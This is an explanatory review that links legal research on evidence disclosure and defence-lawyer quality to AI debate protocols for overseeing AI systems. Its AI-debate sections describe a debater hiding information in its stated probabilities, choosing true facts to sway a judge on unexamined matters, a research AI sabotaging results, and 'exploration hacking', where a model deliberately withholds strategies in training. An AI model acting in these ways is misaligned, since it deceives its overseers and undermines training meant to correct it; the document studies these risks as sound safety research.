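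### What a judge should conclude from silence

Unravelling also stops when a party might not have the evidence, because the judge can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has nothing to show. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, deals with this through the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If both sides are silent, the judge should therefore rule against the side that was better placed to have evidence.

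For example, a farmer accuses a factory of polluting a stream. A water test would settle the question, and nobody can forge one. The factory monitors its discharges and has a test 80% of the time, while the farmer has one 20% of the time. Each side shows a test that helps it and hides one that doesn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, suppose the factory polluted the stream in half:

| | Factory polluted (500 cases) | Factory didn't pollute (500 cases) |
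|---|---|---|
| Someone shows a test | 100 (the farmer) | 400 (the factory) |
| Nobody shows a test | 400 | 100 |

Nobody shows a test in 500 of the 1,000 cases, and the factory is guilty in 400 of those. A judge who rules against the factory in all 500 is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases overall. A judge who tosses a coin in those 500 cases is right in about 750 overall, and one who always rules for the factory in them is right in 600.

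Shin compares such a contest with an arbitrator who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. He finds that the contest is strictly better, because the burden of proof lets the judge learn something even from cases that look inconclusive. In the pollution example, an investigator who found the test half the time and otherwise tossed a coin would be right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge who uses the burden of proof well. Shin's 1996 working paper attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that the more an interested party already knows, the more the judge gains when that party learns a little extra.

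In the pollution example, the whole advantage comes from the inequality between the two sides. If each side had a test half the time, the judge could learn nothing from silence, and accuracy would fall to 75%. So a gap between advocates can help the judge if it's a gap in access to evidence and the judge knows which side has more. If the judge is wrong about which side has more, accuracy falls below chance.

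Kim uses the same kind of model and gives a general formula, which becomes quite simple if the tests are never wrong. Let m be the judge's initial probability that the factory is innocent, f the factory's chance of having a test, and g the farmer's. After silence, the probability that the factory is innocent is:

```
m(1 - f) / [ m(1 - f) + (1 - m)(1 - g) ]
```

With the figures above, this gives 20%. It also implies that a judge who started out more than 80% sure that the factory was innocent should ignore the rule and decide in the factory's favor. Less reliable tests make silence less informative. If a test pointed the right way only 80% of the time, silence would imply a 68% chance that the factory was guilty, down from 80%.

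The burden of proof also affects what the parties gain by hiding evidence. If the factory loses whenever nobody presents a test result, it has no reason to hide an unfavorable one. Kim shows that the party with the burden is therefore indifferent between hiring a neutral expert and a partisan one, while the other party strictly prefers the partisan.

The rule still wrongs the 100 innocent factories that lose because they had no test. Criminal courts don't accept this kind of error, and normally put the burden of proof on the prosecution even when the defendant is more likely to hold the evidence. Courts also often tell jurors not to hold a party's failure to testify against it, and jurors who obey learn nothing from the silence. In an AI debate, the equivalent of the factory rule would put the burden on whichever debater can search more of the relevant material. The case for it is strongest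 in consultancy, where only the consultant has read the story.

### When a better lawyer makes no difference

The sceptics worried mainly that the better advocate would win, but *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) describes conditions under which having the better advocate makes no difference.

In Che and Severinov's model, a party may hold a piece of evidence but can't be sure whether it will help, because the party doesn't know how the judge interprets the law. A lawyer does know. Che and Severinov prove that the verdict is the same whether both sides have lawyers, one side does or neither does, even though one would expect a party without a lawyer to be hurt by its mistakes. They argue that the comparison also applies to good versus poor lawyers.

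The reason is that an unadvised party's mistakes don't change the ruling. When nobody shows any evidence, the judge rules for one side if the law favors it beyond a certain threshold, and otherwise for the other. The unadvised party can work out this threshold, and shows its evidence only if the evidence would win the case were the law exactly at the threshold. It therefore hides helpful evidence only when the law is so favorable that it would have won anyway, and shows harmful evidence only when it would have lost anyway.

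Legal advice starts to matter if a lawyer has a reputation for leaving out favorable evidence that the case doesn't need. The judge then has an innocent explanation for the client's silence and becomes less suspicious of it. Che and Severinov think this makes verdicts less accurate. Legal advice also matters if lawyers are expensive, but then it makes verdicts more accurate. A party with nothing to show hires a lawyer to avoid looking as if it has something to hide, while a party with moderately bad evidence discloses the evidence and saves the fee.

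All of this concerns only how lawyers decide what to show the court, but real lawyers also find evidence. *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998) models a trial in which the parties have to search for evidence and the court treats whatever they submit even-handedly. The outcome can still be biased if searching costs one side less, which is consistent with Galanter's argument.

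The judge's task in these models is also fairly easy. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz observe that much of this literature is about how evidence reaches the court, rather than how the court decides. The judge may not see all the evidence, but understands whatever the parties show. We can therefore learn much from the models about the gap between the advocates, but very little about the gap between the advocates and the judge, which is the one computer scientists working on AI debate have concentrated on.

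### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a protocol that needs far less computing power than the PSPACE theorem assumed. The honest debater carries out the task being debated, which must be feasible, and the judge checks only a small part of it.

Take a review of 2,000 drug trials, with written instructions for grading each trial and combining the grades into a yes or no. People could follow the instructions themselves if they had enough time. They would disagree about some of the trials, so the protocol works with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a qualified reader would call a given trial well run. Alice claims that following the instructions would lead to "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and Bob disputes this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*,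 set out the steps:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes", given the earlier steps that it depends on.
2. Each debater gets a random number from a separate copy of its opponent. The two numbers together settle how the step comes out, at the odds Alice stated, so neither debater can rig the draw.
3. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate and says that Alice's probability is wrong.
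4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge collects many fresh human answers to that one step. Alice loses if her number is too far from theirs, and otherwise she wins.
5. If Bob never objects, the last step gives the verdict.

If "yes" is the right answer, an honest Alice wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever Bob does, and her work grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the honest side can win even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially more computation. Alice only has to do the task properly, so she doesn't have to match Bob's ability. These rules can therefore work even when there is a large gap between the debaters, as well as when the judge is weak.

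The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, that small changes in people's answers don't change the conclusion much. More precisely, if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most a small amount e, the probability of the final "yes" may shift by at most K times e. K is 1 if the instructions are to pick one trial at random and report its grade, but it can be about 2,000 if all 2,000 trials must pass.

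The number of human answers the judge has to collect grows with the square of K, but not with the number of steps. Taken literally, the formula that Holland and colleagues give requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step even when K is 1. Nobody would run a debate this way, and a practical version would need far better constants. But growth with the square of K would still be a problem for fragile arguments, since a K of 2,000 multiplies the number of answers by four million.

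The protocol also requires Alice to write out her full reasoning in steps that people could judge. It therefore stays within Barnes and Christiano's limit of what the debaters could verify themselves, though checking takes the judge much less work.

### Prover-estimator debate

Many questions are too large for either debater to work through in full, and obfuscated arguments become a problem on these questions. The same three researchers address this in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim until they reach one the judge can assess directly.

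Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose her false claim rests on four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 75%, and Alice can't tell which of those probabilities to attack. Her claim needs all four subclaims to be true, so it gets little support if each is only 75% likely.

Bob could abuse this freedom. Suppose Alice is honest and her argument has 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob gives each one a probability of 99%. Alice can hardly prove that 99% is too low, but if the subclaims were independent, the chance of all 100 being true would be only 37%. So the protocol also needs a stability assumption, which is that Alice can find an argument whose conclusion still holds despite small errors in Bob's numbers. If she can, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as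 its opponent, and the judge only has to answer the small question at the end.

Buhl and colleagues point out that when stability fails, the protocol returns no answer. This is better than a wrong answer, but the protocol wouldn't be very useful if it happened on a large share of the questions people care about.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses besides the flaw that Irving reported in March 2026. First, prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty on average over many questions, so it could still fail on a particular one. Second, Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy Alice might use, but that reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, which would make it harder to learn through training.

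### How little the judge has to check

Two results from 2026 quantify the judge's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts how many bits the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other, Bob, points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs. If the computation has s steps, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion. This can't be improved much, because if the answer depends on every one of the n bits in the question, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits.

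These figures are very low, but each step is a single logical operation, and the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always knows where the error is. Li and colleagues ask how many human judgments a debate needs when Bob doesn't know where the error is.

Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the 90 published papers on a subject support it, and she says that 60 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 45 do, so she is wrong about at least 15 of her 60. Bob can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 supported the claim, a single false one could overturn it, and Bob's chance could be as low as one in 50. Li and colleagues therefore add a rule that Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. They measure this by its fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 in the first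 case and 50 in the second. Bob can always choose what to check so that he catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

Each subclaim may rest on further subclaims. If every claim rests on 99 subclaims, there are nearly a million claims three levels down. But if ρ is at most 4 at every level, Bob catches a lying Alice in at least one debate out of 64 on average. If the debate were repeated about 300 times, he would catch her at least once with 99% probability, and each repetition needs only one human judgment.

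In general, the work required grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only use of human judges is to ask them questions. A protocol that required less work would have to exploit some known pattern in how people judge. Li and colleagues' protocol also fixes both weaknesses of prover-estimator debate, because honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

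The drawback is that Alice can't use fragile arguments. A chain of 30 steps that are all necessary has a ρ of 30. Li and colleagues think we should be very suspicious of such an argument anyway if each step relies on a fuzzy human judgment. That's reasonable, but the restriction excludes a lot of useful reasoning, such as an investigator's explanation of a plane crash, which may need every step.

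### Where the guarantees stop

The most serious objection is that these results all treat the human answer to the last small question as correct by definition. Doubly-efficient debate, for instance, guarantees the conclusion people would have reached by following the instructions, so it reproduces any mistakes most of them would have made along the way.

Stability gives some protection against the judge's mistakes. Suppose 60 of the 90 papers support Alice's claim, but the judge would misread five of them. If she lists all 60, Bob can pick one of those five and win. If she lists just the 55 that the judge will read correctly, she still has a majority. Training would then teach her to predict the judge rather than to describe the papers accurately, but the overall verdict would still be right. If the judge misread 20 of the 60 as not supporting the claim, Alice would be left with 40, less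 than a majority, and the honest side would lose even though no one had broken a rule.

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate requires two equally capable models, one of which is truthful, and that this may not be realistic. It proposes ways for a judge to check a single model instead. The objection about equal ability is stronger against prover-estimator debate than against doubly-efficient debate, where the dishonest side may be far more capable. But all of these debate protocols need an opponent who tries to win, because a false step is accepted if the opponent never objects to it.

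Holland and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even if every verdict is correct. There are usually many honest ways to win a debate, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe could pick true facts that also make a particular contractor look careless. The judge would then reach the right verdict about the bridge but also form an opinion about the contractor that nobody had examined.

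A mathematical analysis of doubly-efficient debate shows that Alice can use her probabilities to convey information about something else. The judge tolerates small errors in them, so she can adjust them slightly without hurting her chances of winning. Each step conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. A proposed extra check for discrepancies that persist over many steps narrows this freedom but gives the judge more work. The result measures how much information the transcript carries, and doesn't show that a judge would notice or believe it. It matters more if people read the debates to decide what to do than if the verdict is only a training reward and nobody acts on the transcript.

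Even a protocol without these problems would cover only part of what developers need to know. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
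2. Debaters who play those strategies are rarely wrong.
3. The error rate stays low once the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems about protocols mainly support the second claim, and only if stability holds, obfuscated arguments don't win, and the human answers are good enough. To support the third, the developer would keep training the system through debate while it is in use. To support the fourth, Buhl and colleagues imagine running the AI in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then resetting it, so that a few bad decisions can't do much harm.

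The first claim may be the hardest, because a model could deliberately avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One of their ideas for detecting it is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her rewards hardly fall, that's some evidence that the model wasn't holding back. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong case for a system's safety this way.

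## How much the lawyer changes the outcome of a case

Researchers since Frank and Galanter have tried to measure how much lawyers affect outcomes, apart from the strength of their cases. Most have compared public defenders, appointed counsel and retained counsel in American criminal courts, and in a few places chance decides which lawyer a defendant gets. These studies measure how much the difference between lawyers can change an outcome, but not whether the change brings it closer to the truth.

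### Public defenders and retained counsel

Cohen (2014), in *Who is Better at Defending Criminals?*, compared the results of public defenders, retained lawyers and appointed counsel in felony cases that courts in the 75 most populous American counties resolved in May 2004 and May 2006. The defendant had a publicly provided lawyer in 80% of these cases, according to the UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Research on Indigent Defense* (2020). After adjusting for other differences between the cases, Cohen found that public defenders and retained lawyers got similar results, in both convictions and sentences. Appointed counsel did worse than public defenders.

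Hoffman, Rubin and Shepherd (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Public Defender Effectiveness*, got a quite different result in Denver, where Hoffman was a trial judge. For the 3,777 felony cases from 2002 whose outcome they could measure, they calculated how far each sentence fell below the maximum the defendant faced. By this measure, public defenders' clients did almost five years worse than retained lawyers' clients, and almost three years worse when the charges were equally serious. Appointed counsel did about as well as retained lawyers, though they handled only 214 of the cases.

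Judges sent only 887 of the 3,777 defendants to jail or prison, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the maximum penalties used to calculate it, so these figures don't represent extra years in prison.

Hoffman and colleagues were testing the legal scholar William Stuntz's theory that retained lawyers file more time-consuming motions, and that busy prosecutors offer them better deals to avoid the work. But Denver's public defenders filed slightly more motions than retained lawyers. The two groups also lost the same share of their trials, although only 95 of the cases went to trial.

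Hoffman and colleagues found that retained lawyers handled 29% of all the cases but 42% of those with the most serious charges. Many defendants who counted as too poor to pay seemed to find the money, perhaps from relatives, when the charge was serious. Innocent defendants might also try harder to find it, since they have more reason to borrow for a lawyer than someone whose crime is on video. Public defenders would then get the cases that are hardest to win. The researchers admit that their data can't rule out the other explanation, that public defenders strike worse bargains. They also had no information on defendants' earlier convictions or on who was out on bail.

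*Indigent Injustice* (Clarke, Zottola and colleagues, 2024), the largest synthesis, pooled 41 studies covering more than 2.4 million cases and found a difference in the same direction as the Denver results. Defendants with a public defender or appointed counsel had almost 40% higher odds of conviction than those who hired a lawyer, and less than half the odds of acquittal. Outcomes differed much less between public defenders and appointed counsel, though public defenders' clients pleaded guilty more often and had lower odds of conviction.

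Clarke and colleagues infer from this pattern that poor defendants do worse mainly because courts are biased against them, not because of how their lawyers perform. If money and caseloads were the problem, they argue, the results of public defenders and appointed counsel should differ more. This argument is rather weak, because public defenders often have too many cases and appointed counsel often get too little money, so both could fall behind retained lawyers for different reasons. The researchers also couldn't account for how serious the charges were, because the studies didn't report it consistently.

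Another of their findings suggests a cause that has little to do with advocacy. Defendants with publicly provided lawyers had about 75% lower odds of release before trial. Someone who can pay a lawyer can often pay bail too, and a defendant waiting in jail may accept a bad plea bargain to get out sooner.

### How selection can create or hide a gap

Selection effects can skew all these comparisons in either direction, because outcomes may differ due to which defendants get which lawyers rather than what the lawyers do. For example, suppose two towns each have 800 defendants who use public defenders and 200 who hire a lawyer. Some defendants have a strong defense, such as a good alibi, and others have a weak one.

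| Town and lawyer | Convictions, strong defense | Convictions, weak defense | All convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, public defenders | 96 of 240 (40%) | 448 of 560 (80%) | 544 of 800 (68%) |
| Town A, retained lawyers | 56 of 140 (40%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |
| Town B, public defenders | 160 of 400 (40%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Town B, retained lawyers | 15 of 50 (30%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

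The last column alone is misleading for both towns. In Town A, the two kinds of lawyer are equally good, but retained lawyers' clients are convicted at a rate 16 points lower because people with a strong defense are more willing to pay for a lawyer. In Town B, a retained lawyer cuts every client's chance of conviction by ten points, but people mostly hire one when their defense is weak, so the overall conviction rates are the same for both kinds of lawyer.

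The gap in Denver could have arisen as in Town A, and the lack of a gap in Cohen's figures could have arisen as in Town B. Researchers try to deal with this by comparing defendants with similar charges, ages and criminal records. But court records don't show how good an alibi was, which may have decided whether the defendant hired a lawyer.

Some private lawyers take court appointments alongside their paying clients. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) found that the same lawyers got worse results when appointed than when hired by the client. They concluded that moral hazard was a likelier cause than adverse selection, according to *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026). Moral hazard here means that a lawyer puts less effort into a case when effort brings little reward, while adverse selection would mean that weaker lawyers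 are the ones who take appointments.

Comparing a lawyer's paying clients with the clients the court assigns to the same lawyer holds the lawyer's ability fixed, so any remaining gap in outcomes has to come from something else, such as incentives or the cases themselves. The comparison can't fully separate those two, because the paying clients may have better cases.

### Murder cases in Philadelphia

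The best way to remove a selection effect is to let chance decide who gets which lawyer. Philadelphia has done something very close to this since April 1993 for murder defendants who can't afford a lawyer. A court clerk sends every fifth defendant to the Defender Association, a nonprofit that serves as the city's public defender. A judge appoints private lawyers for the other four.

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this system to compare the two kinds of lawyer. Of 3,412 people charged with murder between 1994 and 2005, the study kept 3,157 after excluding those who could afford a lawyer or had incomplete records. The two groups of defendants were alike in age, race, neighborhood and most of their criminal history. Somewhat fewer of the public defenders' clients had weapons charges (77% against 83%), but a few such differences are likely to arise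 by chance in a comparison of so many characteristics.

Many defendants didn't keep the lawyer they started with. Some hired their own, and the public defenders had to drop others because of a conflict of interest, such as having previously represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, 59.2% of the defendants sent to the public defenders still had one, while 15.5% of the others had gained one. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring the selection effect back.

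Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as chance had first divided them, and then scaled up the difference. Judges gave life sentences to 26.2% of the defendants first assigned to appointed counsel and 19.5% of those first assigned to public defenders. But the assignment changed the type of lawyer for only about 44 defendants in every 100. If those 44 account for the whole difference, the effect on each of them must be larger:

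```
(26.2% - 19.5%) / (59.2% - 15.5%) = about 15 percentage points
```

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. Anderson and Heaton's preferred version also adjusts for the defendant's characteristics and charges:

| Outcome | Average for those first assigned appointed counsel | Estimated change with a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 4 points lower, not statistically significant |
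| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a 19% reduction) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (a 62% reduction) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter (a 24% reduction) |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher (a 76% increase) |

These effects are very large, especially since the public defenders were compared with other qualified lawyers, not with having no lawyer. However, the estimated effect on murder convictions is only 5 points without the adjustments, which isn't statistically significant, and even the 11-point estimate isn't significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes. The reduction in life sentences is much more robust. It appears with or without the adjustments, and also when Anderson and Heaton compare only defendants from the same case, who faced the same witnesses and police investigation.

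They also analyzed the same defendants as most earlier researchers had, comparing them by the lawyer they ended up with and adjusting for what the records contained. By this method, life sentences fell by only 5 points and murder convictions did not fall. So in Philadelphia, as in Town B, the selection effect hid most of what the public defenders achieved.

The public defenders' clients were convicted about as often as other defendants, but more often of a lesser charge than murder. Anderson and Heaton interpret this to mean that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to a lesser charge. Appointed counsel took more cases to trial, where their clients gave up the benefits of a plea bargain and gained few acquittals.

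To find out why, they interviewed judges and lawyers, who mostly described differences in working conditions. Public defenders in the homicide unit earned a salary and worked in teams of two lawyers, with investigators and social workers as needed. The unit had some money for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for it. Judges chose the appointed lawyers, sometimes for reasons unrelated to their ability, and nothing limited how many cases an appointed lawyer could accept.

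The fees were also extremely low. Appointed counsel got a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, and up to $400 for each further day in court. For comparison, in federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but didn't, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours preparing. A lawyer who prepared that long for $2,000 would earn less than $5 an hour. Because the fee rose with days at trial but not with preparation, the lawyers had a reason to prepare little and go to trial often.

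Anderson had worked as a lawyer in another unit of the Defender Association until 2004, which may matter when weighing the interviews. It matters less for the numbers, because the court used its log to decide who went into which group.

### Co-defendants in San Francisco

Philadelphia's fees were unusually low and murder is a rare crime, so the results might not carry over to other places. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov, 2022) studied a wider range of offenses in San Francisco, where pay guidelines call for appointed counsel to earn about as much as comparable public defenders. Co-defendants may want to blame each other, so the public defender's office normally represents only one of them, and the others get appointed counsel. The study compared 7,164 such defendants with their own co-defendants, using cases that ended between 2006 and 2016.

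Defendants with a public defender were 3.9 percentage points (6.4%) less likely to be convicted. Their chance of a prison sentence was 1.8 points (22%) lower, and their expected prison term was about 10% shorter.

A lawyer from the public defender's office has about an hour before the hearing to read the police reports, talk to the defendants and choose one to represent, so the assignment isn't formally random. The head of the office told Shem-Tov that they try to take the person in the most trouble, while people at the local bar association suspected them of taking the easier case. Shem-Tov found no sign of either in the defendants' charges, criminal records or backgrounds. If the office took cases that were harder in ways the records don't include, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

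Co-defendants can also affect each other's results. If a public defender gets illegally obtained evidence thrown out, everyone in the case benefits, and the comparison understates how much the public defender helped. But if the public defender's client gets a good deal by testifying against a co-defendant, the comparison overstates it.

In San Francisco, selection bias ran in the opposite direction from the bias in Philadelphia, because public defenders got the less serious cases. When Shem-Tov compared all defendants, those with public defenders had prison terms about 33% shorter. Adjusting for charges and backgrounds reduced the difference to around 18%, and comparing co-defendants reduced it to around 10%. Since the direction of the bias can change from one city to the next, no rule of thumb can correct an ordinary comparison.

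### Federal courts

Federal courts are supposed to assign poor defendants at random to either salaried public defenders or a panel of private lawyers paid by the hour. *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel* (Iyengar, 2007) relies on this random assignment. For each district and year, Iyengar tested whether a defendant's race, sex, age, citizenship or alleged offense predicted the type of lawyer, and excluded the district-years where they did. About 45,000 cases from 1997 to 2001 remained. This test is weaker evidence of random assignment than a clerk's log would be, because a court could pass it while still steering cases based on a factor missing from the data.

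About 97% of the defendants were found guilty whichever type of lawyer they had. The rate was only 0.3 percentage points higher for panel lawyers' clients than for public defenders' clients, but their sentences were about five months longer. Anderson and Heaton calculate that public defenders' clients received sentences 16% shorter, about half the reduction in average sentence length that they found in Philadelphia. They suggest the effect may have been larger in Philadelphia because lawyers have more influence in murder cases, or because the city's flat fees made its appointed counsel worse.

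The difference in sentences came mostly from drug and weapons cases, in which the law often sets a minimum sentence and judges have little room to be lenient, so the charge matters a great deal. Panel lawyers were over eight percentage points less likely than public defenders to negotiate a guilty plea to a lesser charge. For immigration offenses, however, panel lawyers' clients got sentences about two and a half months shorter than public defenders' clients.

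The Philadelphia, San Francisco and federal studies all compare salaried public defenders with court-appointed private lawyers, whom the government pays by the case or by the hour. They show that public defenders can do much better. They can't be used to estimate what a rich defendant gains by hiring an expensive firm, because no one assigns defendants to such firms at random.

### Differences between individual lawyers

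Averages for types of lawyer can hide large differences within each type. The public defender's office in Las Vegas assigns felony cases to its lawyers at random, so Abrams and Yoon (2007) could compare 76 of them across 11,866 cases in *The Luck of the Draw*. Defendants with a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those with a lawyer at the 10th. Their expected sentence was 1.2 months shorter, in an office where the average sentence was only about seven months.

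Lawyers' records also differ by luck. The 76 lawyers averaged 156 cases each, so if half of all clients went to jail or prison, equally good lawyers would still show a gap of about ten points between the 90th and 10th percentiles. How much of the 14 points reflects ability depends on how well the estimate removes luck. In a later paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), Abrams and Yoon report that they could explain twice as much of the variation in sentences when they knew which lawyer had each case. That is consistent with real differences in ability, though most of the variation could still be unexplained.

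Mikdash and colleagues found smaller differences among appointed lawyers in Travis County, Texas. The county assigns lawyers to misdemeanor cases from an alphabetical list, and the researchers studied 20,895 charges and 180 lawyers. The average dismissal rate was 53%, and moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points. The difference seemed to come from work before trial, such as dealing with prosecutors, and mostly from legally ambiguous cases.

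The same improvement in lawyer quality raised the chance of a dismissal by 7.1% for Black defendants and 3.9% for white defendants. Mikdash and colleagues estimate that if half of appointed lawyers were as good as the current top tenth, the racial gap in jail sentences would shrink by 11%.

Good lawyers are hard to identify in advance. Neither the Las Vegas nor the Texas study found that lawyers from higher-ranked law schools did better, and in Texas they did somewhat worse. The findings on experience conflict. In Las Vegas, public defenders with ten years in the office got their clients sentences 17% shorter than first-year defenders did. In Texas, the better lawyers had less experience, and San Francisco's public defenders outperformed appointed counsel even though their median experience was 6 years, compared with 22 for appointed counsel.

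These findings may be compatible. Ten years in a busy office probably teach a young lawyer a lot, and weaker lawyers may leave before then. A private lawyer who still takes poorly paid misdemeanor appointments after 20 years may do so because they can't get better-paid work.

### Tenants facing eviction

The studies above all compare one lawyer with another. But tenants facing eviction often have no lawyer, while the landlord is usually the sort of repeat player Galanter described. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy tested what happens when such tenants get a lawyer. A Massachusetts legal aid program had more applicants than it could take, and agreed to choose at random whom to offer full representation. The others got only limited help.

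About two thirds of the tenants with the offer kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. The trial covered 129 cases, according to *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*, a summary by the research center J-PAL, so the true difference could be considerably larger or smaller. But a gap that wide is very unlikely to arise by chance.

*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012) describes a companion trial that the same three researchers ran in a specialized housing court. Tenants who weren't offered full representation were referred to a program that provided a lawyer for the day, and the trial found no statistically significant benefit from the offer of full representation. Perhaps a lawyer for the day was enough for most tenants, or perhaps judges who often see unrepresented tenants do more to help them. Either way, the value of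 full representation depends on what help the tenant would otherwise have had, and a single trial in one court can't give a general figure for it.

### Pay, preparation and bargaining

In the three comparisons of public defenders with appointed counsel, the type of lawyer affected the punishment much more than the chance of being convicted on any charge. Public defenders shortened sentences by roughly 10% in San Francisco, 16% in the federal courts and 31% in Philadelphia. Among the statistically significant estimates, the largest drop in convictions on any charge was 6%. This is partly because many defendants plead guilty or face evidence so strong that even an excellent lawyer has little chance of clearing them of every charge.

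Pay clearly matters, partly because lawyers in these systems seem to have done more of whatever the fee schedule rewarded. *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery* argues that flat fees give lawyers a reason to get rid of cases as quickly as possible. Philadelphia's appointed counsel also got a flat fee for preparation, but they earned extra for trial days, and they took more cases to trial than public defenders did. Federal panel lawyers, who used to get a higher hourly rate in court than out of it, settled fewer cases and took about 20 days longer to finish them.

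Lawyers' pay also has an effect. Mikdash and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Landon, which looked at a statewide cut in the hourly pay of appointed lawyers. After the cut, clients were 5.5% less likely to have their cases dismissed and 6.5% more likely to go to jail or prison. The same lawyers may have worked less, or better lawyers may have stopped taking the cases.

There is evidence for both. Agan, Freedman and Owens put more weight on effort. The economist Michael Roach looked at who takes appointments in one Ohio county and found that the gap between appointed counsel and public defenders changed with how much lawyers could earn elsewhere, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Public defenders, attorney quality and trial outcomes*. In three federal districts where Iyengar had detailed information on lawyers, their experience, law school, pay and caseload together explained over half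 of the difference in sentences. In San Francisco, the lawyers' backgrounds accounted for almost all of the difference in convictions but hardly any of the difference in prison terms, though Shem-Tov's estimates became much less precise at that point.

Some of the rest may come from working in an organization, where a lawyer can ask colleagues for advice and hand a case to someone more experienced. *Assembly-Line Public Defense* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) notes that the American Bar Association and most scholars want one public defender to stay with a client from start to finish. Clients of San Francisco's public defenders changed lawyers in 52% of cases, compared with 21% for appointed counsel, but still got better results. They might have done even better with a single lawyer, but the handovers evidently didn't cancel out the office's advantages.

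Iyengar attributes just over half of the difference in federal cases to how well the lawyers handled pleas and sentencing, and most of the rest to which cases they chose to settle. AI debaters can't settle, so a 24% reduction in prison time doesn't estimate how much a stronger debater would gain in front of a judge.

The Philadelphia figures imply that, among defendants who didn't plead guilty, about 72% of those with appointed counsel were convicted, compared with roughly 55% of those with public defenders. Public defenders may have been more persuasive in court because they were better prepared. But the same gap would appear if they were equally persuasive and just better at recognizing hopeless cases, which they then settled with guilty pleas. Anderson and Heaton couldn't tell which explanation was right, because defendants were assigned lawyers at random but weren't sent to trial at random.

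## Whether better lawyers make verdicts truer

Better defense lawyers reduce convictions and punishment, but whether this makes courts more accurate depends on who benefits. Suppose 100 people stand trial, 80 of them guilty and 20 innocent. With ordinary lawyers, juries convict 70 of the guilty and 10 of the innocent. With better lawyers, they convict ten fewer people, which could happen in several ways:

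| | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | All convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawyers | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Better lawyers save ten innocent people | 70 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Better lawyers free ten guilty people | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Better lawyers help five of each | 65 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 70 | 80 |

Court records contain only the total number of convictions, which is the same in the last three rows. So a ten-point fall in convictions could mean that the number of errors halved, rose by half, or stayed the same.

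In the last row, the better lawyers still help innocent clients far more than guilty ones. An innocent person's chance of acquittal rises from 50% to 75%, and a guilty person's from about 13% to 19%. The gap between them, which is the nearest thing in court to truth's advantage, grows from about 38 points to 56. The number of correct verdicts stays the same only because there are four times as many guilty defendants as innocent ones.

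To tell these cases apart, we would need the two conviction rates on the right of this equation, for each kind of lawyer:

```
overall conviction rate = (share innocent x conviction rate of the innocent)
                        + (share guilty x conviction rate of the guilty)
```

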